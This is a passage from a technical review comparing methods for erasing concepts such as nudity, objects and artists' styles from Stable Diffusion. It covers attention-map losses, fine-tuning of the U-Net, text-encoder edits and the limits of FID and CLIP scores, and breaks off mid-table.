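When a concept has no clear name, or its name has several meanings, Forget-Me-Not can first use textual inversion, which freezes the model and learns new token embeddings that make it reproduce the reference pictures. The method then suppresses the attention maps of the learned tokens instead of the name's. In the sample images, this kept more of the original poses and details. It failed for "airplane", although suppressing the word's own maps worked. The paper suggests that minimizing attention to the learned tokens may quickly break the model's ability to generate images.

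### One image position

For example, with a three-token prompt, one image position in one layer might give a weight of 0.5 to the start marker, 0.2 to the end marker and 0.3 to the concept's word. The word adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the loss. If training drives its weight to zero while the other two tokens' scores stay the same, the softmax divides the word's share between them in proportion to their existing weights, giving $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$ to the start marker and $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$ to the end marker.

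In practice the other scores move too. The weights must add up to one, so the loss also falls when the other tokens' scores rise. The loss has a slope of 0.126 with respect to the word's score, −0.09 for the start marker's and −0.036 for the end marker's, so gradient descent lowers the word's score and raises both markers' scores. The slopes shrink as the word's weight falls. At a weight of 0.03, the slope for the word's score is about 0.0017, roughly seventy times smaller, so the last traces of attention take the longest to remove.

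The position still receives a full weighted average of value vectors, but these now come only from the start and end markers. The start marker precedes the word, so its vector contains nothing about the concept, but the end marker's vector can still contain information about it.

Suppose the word contributes one unit of the concept per unit of weight. If the end marker contributes none, the concept's total at this position falls from 0.30 to zero. If the end marker contributes half as much per unit of weight as the word, the total falls from 0.40 to 0.14. If it contributes as much as the word, the total falls from 0.50 to 0.29, so more than half of the concept still reaches the image.

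### What the other tokens carry

A real prompt has many more positions like the end marker. In "a photo of Van Gogh", the end marker and 70 padding positions come after "gogh". They all contain some information about the painter, and the loss covers none of them.

Experiments confirm that these vectors matter to the image. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector of the final end marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. In *Magnet* (2024), the attention maps of padding vectors overlapped with the apple named in the prompt.

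The leftover information has a weaker effect than the word itself. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, masked chosen vectors and compared the resulting images. Masking any single vector except the start marker's left the overall content in place. Masking the prompt's words changed the image far more than masking the same number of padding vectors, and padding vectors farther from the words had less effect.

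They also concluded that the word vectors mostly carry content and that the padding can be seen as carrying style. When they combined one prompt's word vectors with another prompt's padding, the image took on the second prompt's style. If that holds generally, a loss that covers only an artist's name is badly suited to erasing the artist's style.

Some of the freed attention may go to the start marker, which would help the erasure. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025) observed in *Concept Corrector* that the start marker gets a large share of the attention where image features match a prompt poorly. But the loss favors the start marker over the end marker or the padding only if the start marker already has more attention, because the push on each token is proportional to the attention it already has.

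Adding the padding to the loss could weaken other objects in the prompt. *Magnet* found that when a prompt names a bird and a car, each padding vector mixes the two, so suppressing those vectors to remove the bird would also weaken the car.

An experiment on the text encoder gives a rough idea of how much the uncovered positions can matter. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the encoder until a small classifier could not distinguish the vectors of prompts about nudity from those of harmless prompts. One version aligned only the positions of the concept's own words, and a broader version aligned every position except the padding. On one set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate was 93.2% for the unedited model, 28.3% for the narrow version and 1.2% for the broad one. On a second set, the narrow and broad versions had rates of 7.0% and 2.2%, and on a third both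 rates were zero. The narrow version damaged ordinary images slightly less. TEA trains a different component with a different objective, so these figures do not predict how Forget-Me-Not would perform.

### The paper's own tests

*Forget-Me-Not* compares its method with two simpler ones. Token blacklisting deletes the concept's tokens from the vocabulary or swaps them for others, but the concept stays in the weights, where textual inversion can recover it. Deleting the tokens of "Hillary Clinton" can also break "Bill Clinton". Naive fine-tuning trains the model to produce unrelated pictures for the concept's name. It removes the concept, but when the researchers used pictures of men to overwrite Johnny Depp, details from those pictures spread to other concepts. *Forget-Me-Not* supports both comparisons with argument and sample images, not scores.

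They assembled a set of test concepts, ConceptBench, from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. It covers identities (people, franchises, animal breeds and brands), objects such as broccoli and motorcycles, and styles such as Van Gogh and pixel art. When they erased Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from one model, Bill Gates and Emma Watson remained recognizable, although images of Gates and of "man" changed slightly in pose and style. They report that the method struggles with abstract concepts and may need manual tuning for each one.

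Their main measurement, the Memorization Score, uses textual inversion. They learn a token for pictures of a concept twice, once with the original model and once with the edited one. The text encoder encodes both tokens, and each token's score is the cosine similarity between its encoding and that of the concept's name. A lower score after editing means that the token needed for those pictures has moved away from the name. They average five runs to reduce randomness.

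| Concept | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.095 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 | 0.836 | 0.112 |
| Zebra | 0.972 | 0.899 | 0.073 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.811 | 0.129 |
| Apple | 0.696 | 0.493 | 0.203 |
| Horse | 0.877 | 0.808 | 0.069 |
| Van Gogh | 0.916 | 0.684 | 0.232 |

Every score fell, but it is hard to say how much forgetting a drop of 0.07 represents. The table has no scores for the baselines or for concepts the model should keep, so the drops could reflect general damage as well as forgetting. The score also measures which token would fit the old pictures, not whether typing "horse" still produces a horse, which is what a user cares about.

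### Cross-attention against the whole U-Net

The researchers minimized the same attention loss twice, once training only the cross-attention layers and once training the entire U-Net, with the same settings except for the number of steps. Both versions could erase a concept, but the fully trained U-Net lost its general ability to generate images after fewer steps. When the target was broccoli, it lost that ability before the broccoli was erased.

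One explanation is that when every weight can change, the optimizer can shrink the attention maps by corrupting the image features that the queries come from, which the loss doesn't penalize. An objective that also specifies the noise prediction would penalize this shortcut. The ablation is therefore good evidence that cross-attention is the safer component to fine-tune with this loss, but weak evidence about other objectives. It also relies on sample images of a few concepts, without scores.

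### Suppressing attention inside a segmented region

MACE also trains on attention maps, but first it applies a closed-form edit that changes the keys and values of the words around the target phrase and leaves those of the phrase itself unchanged. In a prompt about an airplane, the surrounding words then produce roughly the keys and values they would if the prompt said "sky" instead.

MACE then turns to the phrase itself. Lu and colleagues generate eight pictures of the concept and use Grounded-SAM, an image segmentation tool, to mark the region where it appears. If $M^{(l)}_j$ is the attention map of token $j$ in layer $l$, and $R$ is a mask with the value 1 inside that region and 0 outside, training minimizes

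$$\sum_{j\in N}\sum_{l}\big\lVert M^{(l)}_j\odot R\big\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the map and the mask cell by cell. A weight of 0.3 on the airplane adds 0.09 to the loss, and the same weight in the background adds nothing. Forget-Me-Not would penalize both.

The two methods also train different weights. MACE freezes the query matrices and learns a correction to the key and value matrices for each concept, using 50 training steps. The correction is a LoRA, the product of two thin matrices that together have far fewer parameters than the full matrix.

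Forget-Me-Not samples noise levels uniformly, while MACE concentrates on the less noisy ones. Early in generation, when the image is still mostly noise, the model forms a vague outline that could become almost any person. Lu and colleagues argue that changing those steps to erase Paul Walker would also affect other people named Paul.

### How well the two losses erase

Lu and colleagues tested both losses on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of objects and animals, and used CLIP to classify the images that the edited models produced. For nudity, they counted exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. They compared their results with those of other methods, including Kumari and colleagues' concept ablation.

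| Method | Accuracy on the erased class (%) | Accuracy on the other nine classes (%) | Nudity detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.63 | 98.63 | 743 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96.96 | 96.73 | 424 |
| Concept ablation | 98.34 | 98.56 | 838 |
| ESD-x | 26.93 | 97.32 | 315 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 98.45 | 182 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 97.35 | 111 |

Forget-Me-Not barely affected the objects. After it was used to erase "airplane", CLIP recognized airplanes in 96.76% of the images, slightly more than the 96.06% for the unedited model. It did remove over 40% of the nudity detections. When Lu and colleagues used it to erase 100 artists at once, the CLIP score between the images and the erased artists' prompts stayed at 29.63. ESD-x, UCE and MACE also change only cross-attention layers, so the choice of component does not explain Forget-Me-Not's weak results.

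The settings may partly explain Forget-Me-Not's poor result. Lu and colleagues used each method's recommended configuration, but Forget-Me-Not says that some concepts need individual tuning. The method was also not designed to erase 100 concepts at once. Concept ablation performed no better on objects, so a loss that specifies the noise prediction does not guarantee success in this test either.

MACE did much better with a similar loss, but it's hard to tell how much of its success came from the loss. In an ablation on 100 celebrities, the closed-form edit alone left 67.8% of the erased faces recognizable. The complete method reduced this to 4.3% and kept 84.6% of the other celebrities recognizable, compared with 93.9% in the unedited model. Every variant in that ablation included the closed-form edit, so the results don't show how well the attention loss works when the surrounding words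 still carry the concept.

MACE's high score on the other classes may not carry over to closely related concepts. CIFAR-10's classes are fairly distinct from one another, and in the dog-breed test by Shi and colleagues, MACE also erased nearly all the neighboring breeds.

A further ablation compared the two trainable matrices.

| Matrices trained | Steps | Accuracy on erased celebrities (%) | Accuracy on other celebrities (%) |
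|---|---|---|---|
| Key only | 50 | 12.72 | 80.54 |
| Value only | 50 | 0.77 | 38.65 |
| Value only | 5 | 12.72 | 80.45 |
| Key and value | 50 | 4.31 | 84.56 |

Training only the value matrices for 50 steps erased almost everyone, including many celebrities the model was supposed to keep. A value matrix does not enter its own layer's attention map, so it can reduce the loss only by changing the image features that later layers receive. This may be why the training affected so many other people. Stopping after five steps avoided most of the damage but gave about the same result as training the keys alone.

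### Whether a faint map means an erased concept

A later paper, *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), gives further reason not to treat a faint attention map as proof of erasure. Attention was concentrated after successful erasures, much as in an unedited model, but scattered over irrelevant parts of the image when the erasure of "horse" or "couch" failed. An object can therefore survive even after its word loses a clear map. This is a correlation, and it does not show what happens when training deliberately forces the map toward zero.

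A loss on a word's attention map also assumes that the word will be in the prompt. Meng and colleagues object that users can request a concept without naming it. Their example is "A woman looking seductive", which can lead edited models to produce nudity. Their method instead finds the affected region by comparing features of the partly generated image with the end marker of a separate prompt that names the concept, because that marker encodes the meaning of the whole phrase.

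Even when the prompt contains the word, its position can be hard to find. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that when the mapping from words to tokens shifted on Flux, blanking the target word's columns in the attention maps did not stop the model from generating the concept.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark that tests concept erasure with prompts that describe a concept as well as prompts that name it, counts Forget-Me-Not among the methods that focus on breaking the link between a concept and its name. This is close to the method's stated aim, which is to separate a concept's prompts from its visual content, not to delete the content.

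## What does changing the rest of the denoiser add, and what does it cost?

Cross-attention edits mainly break the link between a concept and its name. The rest of the denoiser can still generate the concept, and often does when a prompt implies it without naming it. Fine-tuning those other layers weakens the concept in these cases too, but it can also damage the model's images of things that look similar. Much of that damage seems to depend on the training objective, and FID, the usual measure of image quality, often doesn't reflect it.

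### How layers without access to the prompt can draw a concept

About 95% of the U-Net's weights lie outside cross-attention, most of them in convolutions, feed-forward layers and self-attention. A convolution computes new features for each cell of the grid from a small patch of neighboring cells. It uses the same weights at every position, so it can respond to a local pattern such as a swirling brushstroke wherever one appears. A feed-forward layer transforms the features at each position separately. None of these layers receives text vectors.

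If a user types "rush hour in Los Angeles", cross-attention adds information about a city and its traffic to the image features. As the noise recedes, rough shapes appear on the road, and the other layers sharpen them into cars because similar shapes in the training images were cars. The prompt has no token for "car", so there is no "car" attention map to suppress. Editing the keys and values of "car" affects this picture only to the extent that the vectors for "rush hour" overlap with those for "car".

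An edit to the other layers depends instead on what the picture looks like. Take a linear layer that multiplies image features $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. One plain gradient step on an image of the target concept changes the matrix by $-r\,g\,h^{T}$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output and $r$ is the learning rate. For another image with features $h'$, the layer's output then changes by

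$$-r\,(h^{T}h')\,g.$$

The dot product $h^{T}h'$ measures how much the features of the two images overlap. If all feature vectors have length 1 and a Munch sky overlaps with a Van Gogh field by 0.7, the sky changes 70% as much as the field. A golf ball with an overlap of 0.1 changes 10% as much. A cross-attention edit can use the painters' names to treat similar brushwork differently, but this calculation does not include the names. These proportions are only a guide, because real training takes many steps with a more elaborate optimizer.

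ESD-u trains the layers outside cross-attention, about 816 million weights, and freezes the 44 million weights in cross-attention. The words "Van Gogh" still produce their original keys and values, so information about the painter still reaches the image features, and only the surrounding layers can learn to counteract it. Fine-tuning the whole U-Net trains both groups of weights, so it can also weaken the signal from the name itself.

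### ESD-u on painters and objects

Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for concepts that a model should not produce under any prompt, such as nudity, and ESD-x for styles that users request by name. The calculation above fits their sample images, in which erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also changed images in the styles of other painters.

"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" measures the effect on objects with ten easily recognized ImageNet classes. The experiment used ten ESD-u models, each with one class erased, and 500 images of every class generated from the prompt "an image of a [class name]". A ResNet-50 classifier then labeled the images, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives five of the ten classes and the average of all ten.

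| Class erased | Its accuracy before (%) | Its accuracy after (%) | Accuracy on the other nine before (%) | Accuracy on the other nine after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 | 5.8 | 76.1 | 65.6 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 77.4 | 51.5 |
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Average of ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

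Churches were the hardest to erase, and the classifier still recognized more than half of them. Parachutes often lost only the ribs of the canopy. ESD-u erased the French horn almost completely, but accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 26 points and their images were visibly distorted. More successful erasure doesn't always do more damage, since erasing golf balls removed nearly all of them and lowered accuracy on the other classes by about 10 points.

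UCE, which edits only the cross-attention key and value matrices, did better on the same ten classes, both at removing the target and at sparing the others. Erasing objects from prompts that name them therefore does not require changing the rest of the denoiser. Because UCE also uses a different objective, the comparison does not show that cross-attention is the better component to edit for objects.

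*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) compared ESD-x and ESD-u, which share an objective, on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognized the erased concept in 3.6% of images after ESD-x and 1.0% after ESD-u. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 71.3% after ESD-x and 70.4% after ESD-u, so training eighteen times as many weights lowered it by less than one point in this test. This is compatible with the damage to other painters' styles, because unrelated concepts share fewer visual features with the target than another painter's style does with Van Gogh's.

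The same study also tested how well each edited model could finish a picture of the erased concept that the original model had begun. The original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the edited model ran the rest.

| Who finished the picture | Concept recognized after a 5-step start (%) | After a 10-step start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| ESD-x | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 32.5 | 36.9 |

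ESD-u's advantage grew the longer the original model had worked on the picture. We would expect this if ESD-u's edit responds to how the picture looks, while ESD-x's responds mainly to the prompt. But ESD-u still completed more than a third of the pictures, so it had not removed the concept from the denoiser. One reason may be that ESD trains on latents generated by the model being edited. As the erasure takes hold, those latents contain less and less of the concept, so the layers get little training in steering away from a picture that already clearly shows it.

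### Stronger erasure and what FID misses

Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with ESD-u at three values of the strength parameter $\eta$ and tested each model on 1,000 images from each of the ten object classes. They also computed FID on 30,000 COCO captions for the two weaker settings.

| Setting | Nudity removed | Loss of object accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 14.50 |
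| $\eta = 1$ | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| $\eta = 3$ | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| $\eta = 10$ | 92% | 34% | not reported |

Each increase in $\eta$ erased less additional nudity and did more harm to object accuracy. Raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 removed another 5% of the original nudity and doubled the loss in object accuracy. Raising it from 3 to 10 removed 4% more and reduced object accuracy by another 20%. At $\eta = 1$, erasing nudity harmed object accuracy about half as much as erasing one of the ten object classes harmed accuracy on the other nine. Nudity shares fewer features with objects like garbage trucks and golf balls than those objects share with each other.

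FID got worse at $\eta = 3$, so it can detect severe damage, but it improved at $\eta = 1$ even though the edited model was worse at drawing objects. Erasing nudity can improve FID because COCO images lack nudity. FID also barely changes when a model gets worse at drawing subjects that COCO's captions rarely mention, such as French horns.

FID also compares whole sets of images and doesn't check whether each image matches its prompt. If the prompts asked for cats and dogs equally often, and a model drew dogs for the cat prompts and cats for the dog prompts, the full set would contain the same mixture as before, so FID would hardly change. Similarly, a model that gives the banana the dog's color can produce a realistic picture of the wrong scene.

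### Damage to composition

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of damage by testing composition, a model's ability to combine several objects, attributes and positions as the prompt specifies. For example, when prompted with "a green banana and a brown dog", several edited models left out an object or gave it the wrong color.

All their tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity as the target. They compared sixteen erasure methods on two benchmarks, after excluding prompts that mentioned the target. T2I-CompBench++ covers eight skills, including color, texture, spatial relations and counting. GenEval covers five simpler tasks, such as drawing two named objects together. They also measured how often each method removed nudity on 200 I2P prompts and computed FID on COCO.

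ESD removed nudity in 93.0% of cases. Its FID was 17.96, against 17.87 for the unedited model, a difference that would normally count as no damage. But its average score on T2I-CompBench++ fell by 10.5%, with losses of 27.2% on color and 26.3% on two-dimensional spatial relations. On GenEval, its single-object score fell only slightly, from 0.925 to 0.903, but its two-object score fell from 0.351 to 0.240 and its counting score from 0.281 to 0.209.

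ESD also made the model worse at generating concepts close to the target. The researchers used ChatGPT to remove the nudity from the prompts, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". ESD's score for matching these harmless prompts fell by 9.2%.

| Method | Nudity removed (%) | Change on T2I-CompBench++ (%) | Change on GenEval (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | – | – | 17.87 |
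| SPM | 59.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 18.04 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0 | +1.5 | 18.34 |
| UCE | 93.5 | +1.2 | −4.1 | 18.24 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 32.0 | −3.5 | −5.4 | 17.71 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −10.5 | −11.1 | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −16.6 | −15.9 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | −36.6 | −10.2 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100 | −48.2 | −70.2 | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | −83.7 | −96.5 | 73.11 |

AdvUnlearn is the clearest case of FID failing to reveal damage to a model. Its T2I-CompBench++ score fell by more than a third, but its FID rose by only 0.61. FID did reveal the damage to EraseDiff, which lost nearly all of its T2I-CompBench++ score.

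Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Several edited models score higher than the original on shape, UCE by 15.8%, though there is no obvious reason why erasing nudity would improve a model's shapes. Percentages can also make small changes look large. ESD's 30.8% loss on GenEval's position task is a drop from 0.033 to 0.023, and the unedited model was already failing almost every prompt.

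Komaei Koma and colleagues see a consistent trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving composition, although ACE, a 2025 method, removed nearly all the nudity without a measurable loss in composition. They also suggest that localized editing preserves composition better than fine-tuning across the model. But their data do not isolate the effect of which layers are edited. They group Forget-Me-Not with the global methods even though its standard version trains only cross-attention, and they do not state which variant of ESD they ran. MACE and UCE both edit key and value matrices, yet MACE lost 16.6% on T2I-CompBench++ while UCE gained slightly. Among these methods, the objective and its settings seem to matter at least as much as the choice of layers.

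### Fine-tuning the whole U-Net

The strongest argument for training every weight comes from memorized images. Some prompts make Stable Diffusion produce a near copy of one training picture, such as a film poster. Kumari and colleagues selected eight such cases and tried to replace the copies with varied pictures of similar content. They used ChatGPT to paraphrase each prompt, and many of the paraphrases produced the same copy. They used the original prompt and the three paraphrases that did so most often as targets, and the ten that did so least often as anchors.

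They tried the same training objective on the key and value matrices, on the text embedding and on the full U-Net. The full U-Net worked best for memorized images. It reduced the average share of near copies, as judged by a copy-detection model, from 60.1% to 0.3%, and the share for a Captain Marvel poster from 95.0% to 0.5%. For specific characters such as Snoopy and R2D2, the three choices performed comparably. The full U-Net's advantage on memorized images would make sense if each image is tied to many wordings, because editing the link to one wording would leave the others intact. The size of that advantage is unknown, though, because the published scores for memorized images cover only the full U-Net.

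Training the whole U-Net with the attention loss of *Forget-Me-Not* quickly ruined the model, probably because nothing constrained the resulting image. Kumari and colleagues constrain it with a target for the noise prediction and the ordinary diffusion training loss on images of the anchor. The added loss helps the model retain its knowledge of ordinary cats while it forgets Grumpy Cat.

Another whole-U-Net method, which Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested, first fine-tunes the model to produce more of the target and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. If $\theta^{*}$ are the original weights and $\theta'$ the weights after training toward the concept, the edited weights are

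$$\theta = \theta^{*} - \beta\,(\theta' - \theta^{*}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the reversal. This edit left much less for the model to complete. When the original model had drawn the first ten steps, the classifier recognized the concept in 6.1% of finished pictures, against 36.9% for ESD-u. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 60.4%, ten points below ESD-u's. A more thorough removal from the denoiser can therefore cost much more than ESD-u does.

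### One objective on six sets of weights

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of components with a fixed objective. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with pairs of images. Each pair has a painting in his style and a realistic version of the same scene made by an image-editing model. Training teaches the denoiser to turn a noisy copy of the painting into the realistic version.

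The target prediction follows from how noise enters an image. If $z$ is the latent of the painting and $\epsilon$ the noise, the noisy latent is $z_t = a z + s\epsilon$, where $a$ and $s$ depend on the step. A prediction $\hat\epsilon$ implies that the clean image is $(z_t - s\hat\epsilon)/a$. Setting this equal to the latent $z_{\text{ref}}$ of the realistic version and solving for the prediction gives

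$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{z_t - a\,z_{\text{ref}}}{s}.$$

For example, suppose one number in the painting's latent is 0.8, its counterpart in the realistic version is 0.2, the noise is 0.5, and the step has $a = 0.8$ and $s = 0.6$. The noisy value is $0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94$. A normal denoiser should predict 0.5, which recovers the painting's 0.8. The new target is $(0.94 - 0.16)/0.6 = 1.3$, which recovers the realistic version's 0.2.

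Xiang and colleagues trained the denoiser to make this prediction both with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. A third loss, described below, protects other images. They kept this setup fixed and varied only which weights training could change. To test whether the model could still generate images in Van Gogh's style, they used TINA+, a probe that tries to recover the concept by image inversion without any text.

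| Weights trained | Number (millions) | Style recovered without text (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0 | 76 | 14.0 |
| Cross-attention, key and value only | 19.2 | 46 | 21.1 |
| All cross-attention | 44.0 | 2 | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 | 0 | 14.2 |
| Self-attention and cross-attention | 93.5 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Everything except cross-attention | 815.4 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Whole U-Net | 859.3 | 0 | 14.4 |

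Training weights outside cross-attention helps. Training self-attention alone, about 6% of the U-Net, eliminated text-free recovery and barely changed FID. Also training the remaining convolutions and feed-forward layers brought no further gain on either measure. After self-attention training, an attack that searches for prompts still revived the style in 3 of 50 cases, so the researchers chose to train both kinds of attention.

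Fine-tuning cross-attention gave the worst FID, the opposite of what ESD's images of painters would suggest. This is probably because of the empty prompt, whose 77 vectors are the same for every picture. New key and value matrices therefore produce the same keys and values for a Van Gogh as for a photograph of a kitchen, and with the queries frozen, the layers can do little to change one picture without changing the other. The objective therefore favors layers that respond to the image itself. A loss that covered only named prompts might rank the components differently.

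The low FID of the larger edits was measured on COCO captions, so it does not show whether the model can still produce the styles of Monet and Munch, where ESD-u caused problems.

### Limiting the damage

*CRCE* (2025) criticizes ESD for removing its target without considering related or unrelated concepts. A retention loss addresses this by penalizing differences between the edited and original models' predictions on images that should stay the same. Xiang and colleagues use their realistic pictures for this, so they don't need to collect a separate set. Adding the loss lowered FID from 22.0 to 14.7, while text-free recovery stayed at zero. But the loss directly protects only the images it includes, much as UCE directly protects only the concepts on its preserve list.

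Developers can also restrict training to selected weights. A common approach computes the gradient of the loss on images of the target, ranks the weights by gradient size, and updates only the highest-ranked ones. Causal tracing is another way to choose them. To erase nudity, Xiang and colleagues updated only the top 10% of weights outside cross-attention. Text-free recovery fell from 42.4% to zero, FID rose from 14.0 to 15.5, and the CLIP score did not change. They combined this selection with their retention loss, so these results can't be attributed to the selection alone.

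Updating only selected weights can still damage a model's other abilities. SalUn also chooses weights by their gradients, and it lost almost half of its score on T2I-CompBench++ in the composition study. Mola, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *SPARE*, combine a gradient-based mask with a retention loss and report better results on UnlearnCanvas than earlier methods. But they set the mask to 0% sparsity for that benchmark, so it blocked no updates, and the improvement must come from other parts of the method.

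## Can a concept be erased from the text encoder alone?

A small change to the text encoder alone can erase a landmark, a cartoon character or a painter's style in seconds, at least for prompts that name the concept. Because this leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, the denoiser can still draw the concept if another wording produces the right text vectors. Every prompt passes through the encoder, so a careless edit can damage any image the model makes.

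### Tokens, embeddings and weights

Blocking a token, changing its embedding and changing the encoder's weights are easy to confuse. The table shows each applied to the name "Van Gogh", which the encoder receives as the tokens "van" and "gogh".

| Intervention | What changes | Effect on "the painter of Starry Night" |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a token | nothing in the model; a filter rejects or deletes "gogh" | none |
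| Changing a token's embedding | the 768 numbers stored for "gogh" | none, because the prompt uses other tokens |
| Changing the encoder's weights | the layers that turn all tokens into text vectors | possible, depending on the training |

Meng and colleagues describe two more elaborate filters that don't rely on spelling alone. Latent Guard adds a trained layer on top of the encoder to check the prompt's vectors for a concept, and GuardT2I uses a language model to translate those vectors back into plain words. These filters may catch a paraphrase, but a user can remove them as easily as an image filter.

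An edit to a token's embedding stays in the model, but it affects only prompts that contain that token. Editing the embedding for "van" also affects prompts for delivery vans.

Confusingly, researchers also use "embedding" for the vectors that the encoder produces. Nan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, edit these vectors while the model runs and leave the encoder's weights alone. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a text vector $x$ as a combination of learned features $f_i$:

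$$x \approx \sum_i z_i f_i.$$

Each weight $z_i$ measures how strongly a feature is present. To erase a concept, the method sets the weights of the features that belong only to that concept to zero and rebuilds the vector from the rest. It keeps the features that the target shares with other concepts, which should protect those concepts. Erasing another concept only requires setting more weights to zero, with no further training.

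### Arguments for and against editing the encoder

The text encoder is about a seventh the size of the U-Net and encodes each prompt only once. The U-Net runs about fifty times per image, and Nan and colleagues argue that even minor changes to it can therefore have unexpected effects. Few text encoders are in common use, so an edited one might also work in several models.

Farashah and colleagues give a more formal argument for TEA, their method of training the encoder against a classifier. The frozen denoiser learns about the prompt only through its text vectors. If nothing can distinguish the vectors of prompts about nudity from those of harmless prompts, the denoiser can't treat the two groups differently either. Let $R_c$ be the share of images that show the concept when prompts ask for it, and $R_0$ the share when they don't. Then

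$$R_c \le R_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H}.$$

Each classifier in a family $\mathcal H$ flags some share of each of the two groups, and $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest gap between those shares that any of the classifiers achieves. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and this gap is at most 5 percentage points, prompts about nudity produce it at most 6% of the time.

The bound concerns averages over two groups of prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker's prompt that resembles neither group. It also requires the family of classifiers to include ones that sort text vectors by how likely they are to produce the concept. TEA trains one small network as its classifier, which could miss differences that the denoiser can use.

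Farashah and colleagues use a language model to write a harmless partner for each of TEA's training prompts, such as "a woman in summer dress in garden" for "a topless woman in garden". Training takes seconds and teaches the encoder to make the two prompts in each pair indistinguishable, while a second loss keeps the harmless prompts' vectors close to their original values.

That second loss addresses the main objection to editing the encoder, which is that all prompts share it. Applying ESD's objective to the encoder makes image quality collapse, and AdvUnlearn adds a term to protect other prompts. Even the empty prompt used in classifier-free guidance passes through the encoder. The start marker comes first in every prompt and has the same vector in all of them, so an edit that moves this vector changes the input to every image.

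Another objection, noted by Kim and Qi, is that one approach to fine-tuning CLIP needs a large, carefully curated set of matched safe and unsafe texts and images. Not all encoder methods need this much data, since the two described next need four photographs and a single short prompt.

### Few-shot unlearning

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, start from textual inversion and ask whether a similar technique could make a model forget a concept instead of learning one. Their method reverses the usual training loss and applies it to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

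1. Take two of four real photographs of the concept and add a random amount of noise to each.
2. Put the concept's name into a template such as "a photo of a {name}", and encode the prompt.
3. Have the frozen U-Net predict the noise.
4. Adjust the encoder to make the prediction worse.

With $\epsilon$ as the true noise, $x_t$ as the noisy picture and $\tau(y^*)$ as the text vectors of the prompt, the encoder minimizes

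$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tau(y^*))\rVert^2.$$

This is gradient ascent on the denoising loss. The loss can always increase, so training has no natural end. Fuchi and Takagi stop after four passes over the photographs for proper nouns and five for common nouns, which is eight and ten updates respectively at two photographs per step. They train the feed-forward layers in all twelve blocks and the self-attention layer in the last block, and freeze the rest.

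Erasing Van Gogh's style took 7 to 8 seconds. In the same comparison, UCE took ten minutes (other researchers report under one minute), ESD-x took an hour, and SPM, which trains small adapters in the U-Net, took two and a half hours.

The method also doesn't require the user to choose a substitute concept. After training, prompts for the Eiffel Tower produced other towers, prompts for Snoopy produced a dog, and prompts for bananas produced something like other fruit. Fuchi and Takagi believe that a slight change to the encoder moves a concept's vectors only a short distance, to those of a related concept.

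The number and kind of pictures affect how well the concept is erased. With random noise in place of photographs, the Eiffel Tower stayed clearly recognizable. With two photographs, it was still present, though hard to make out in some images. Four generated images worked less well than four real ones. The tower disappeared from some results, others showed something unidentifiable, and the concept tended to turn into a building instead of a tower.

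Common nouns took longer to erase than names. Snoopy and the Eiffel Tower disappeared early, but bananas disappeared only at the end of the fifth pass. The method failed on churches and parachutes. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that "church" covers too large a region of the encoder's space for a small shift to leave it.

### Why the CLIP scores are hard to trust

They then scored the edited models with CLIP, using ten images per prompt. A lower score for the erased concept would normally mean better erasure, and a score close to the unedited model's for other concepts would mean better preservation.

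| Method | Eiffel Tower (erased) | Tokyo Tower | Triumphal arch | Monet (erased) | Van Gogh | Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.276 | 0.264 | 0.267 |
| ESD-x | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.276 | 0.264 | 0.267 |
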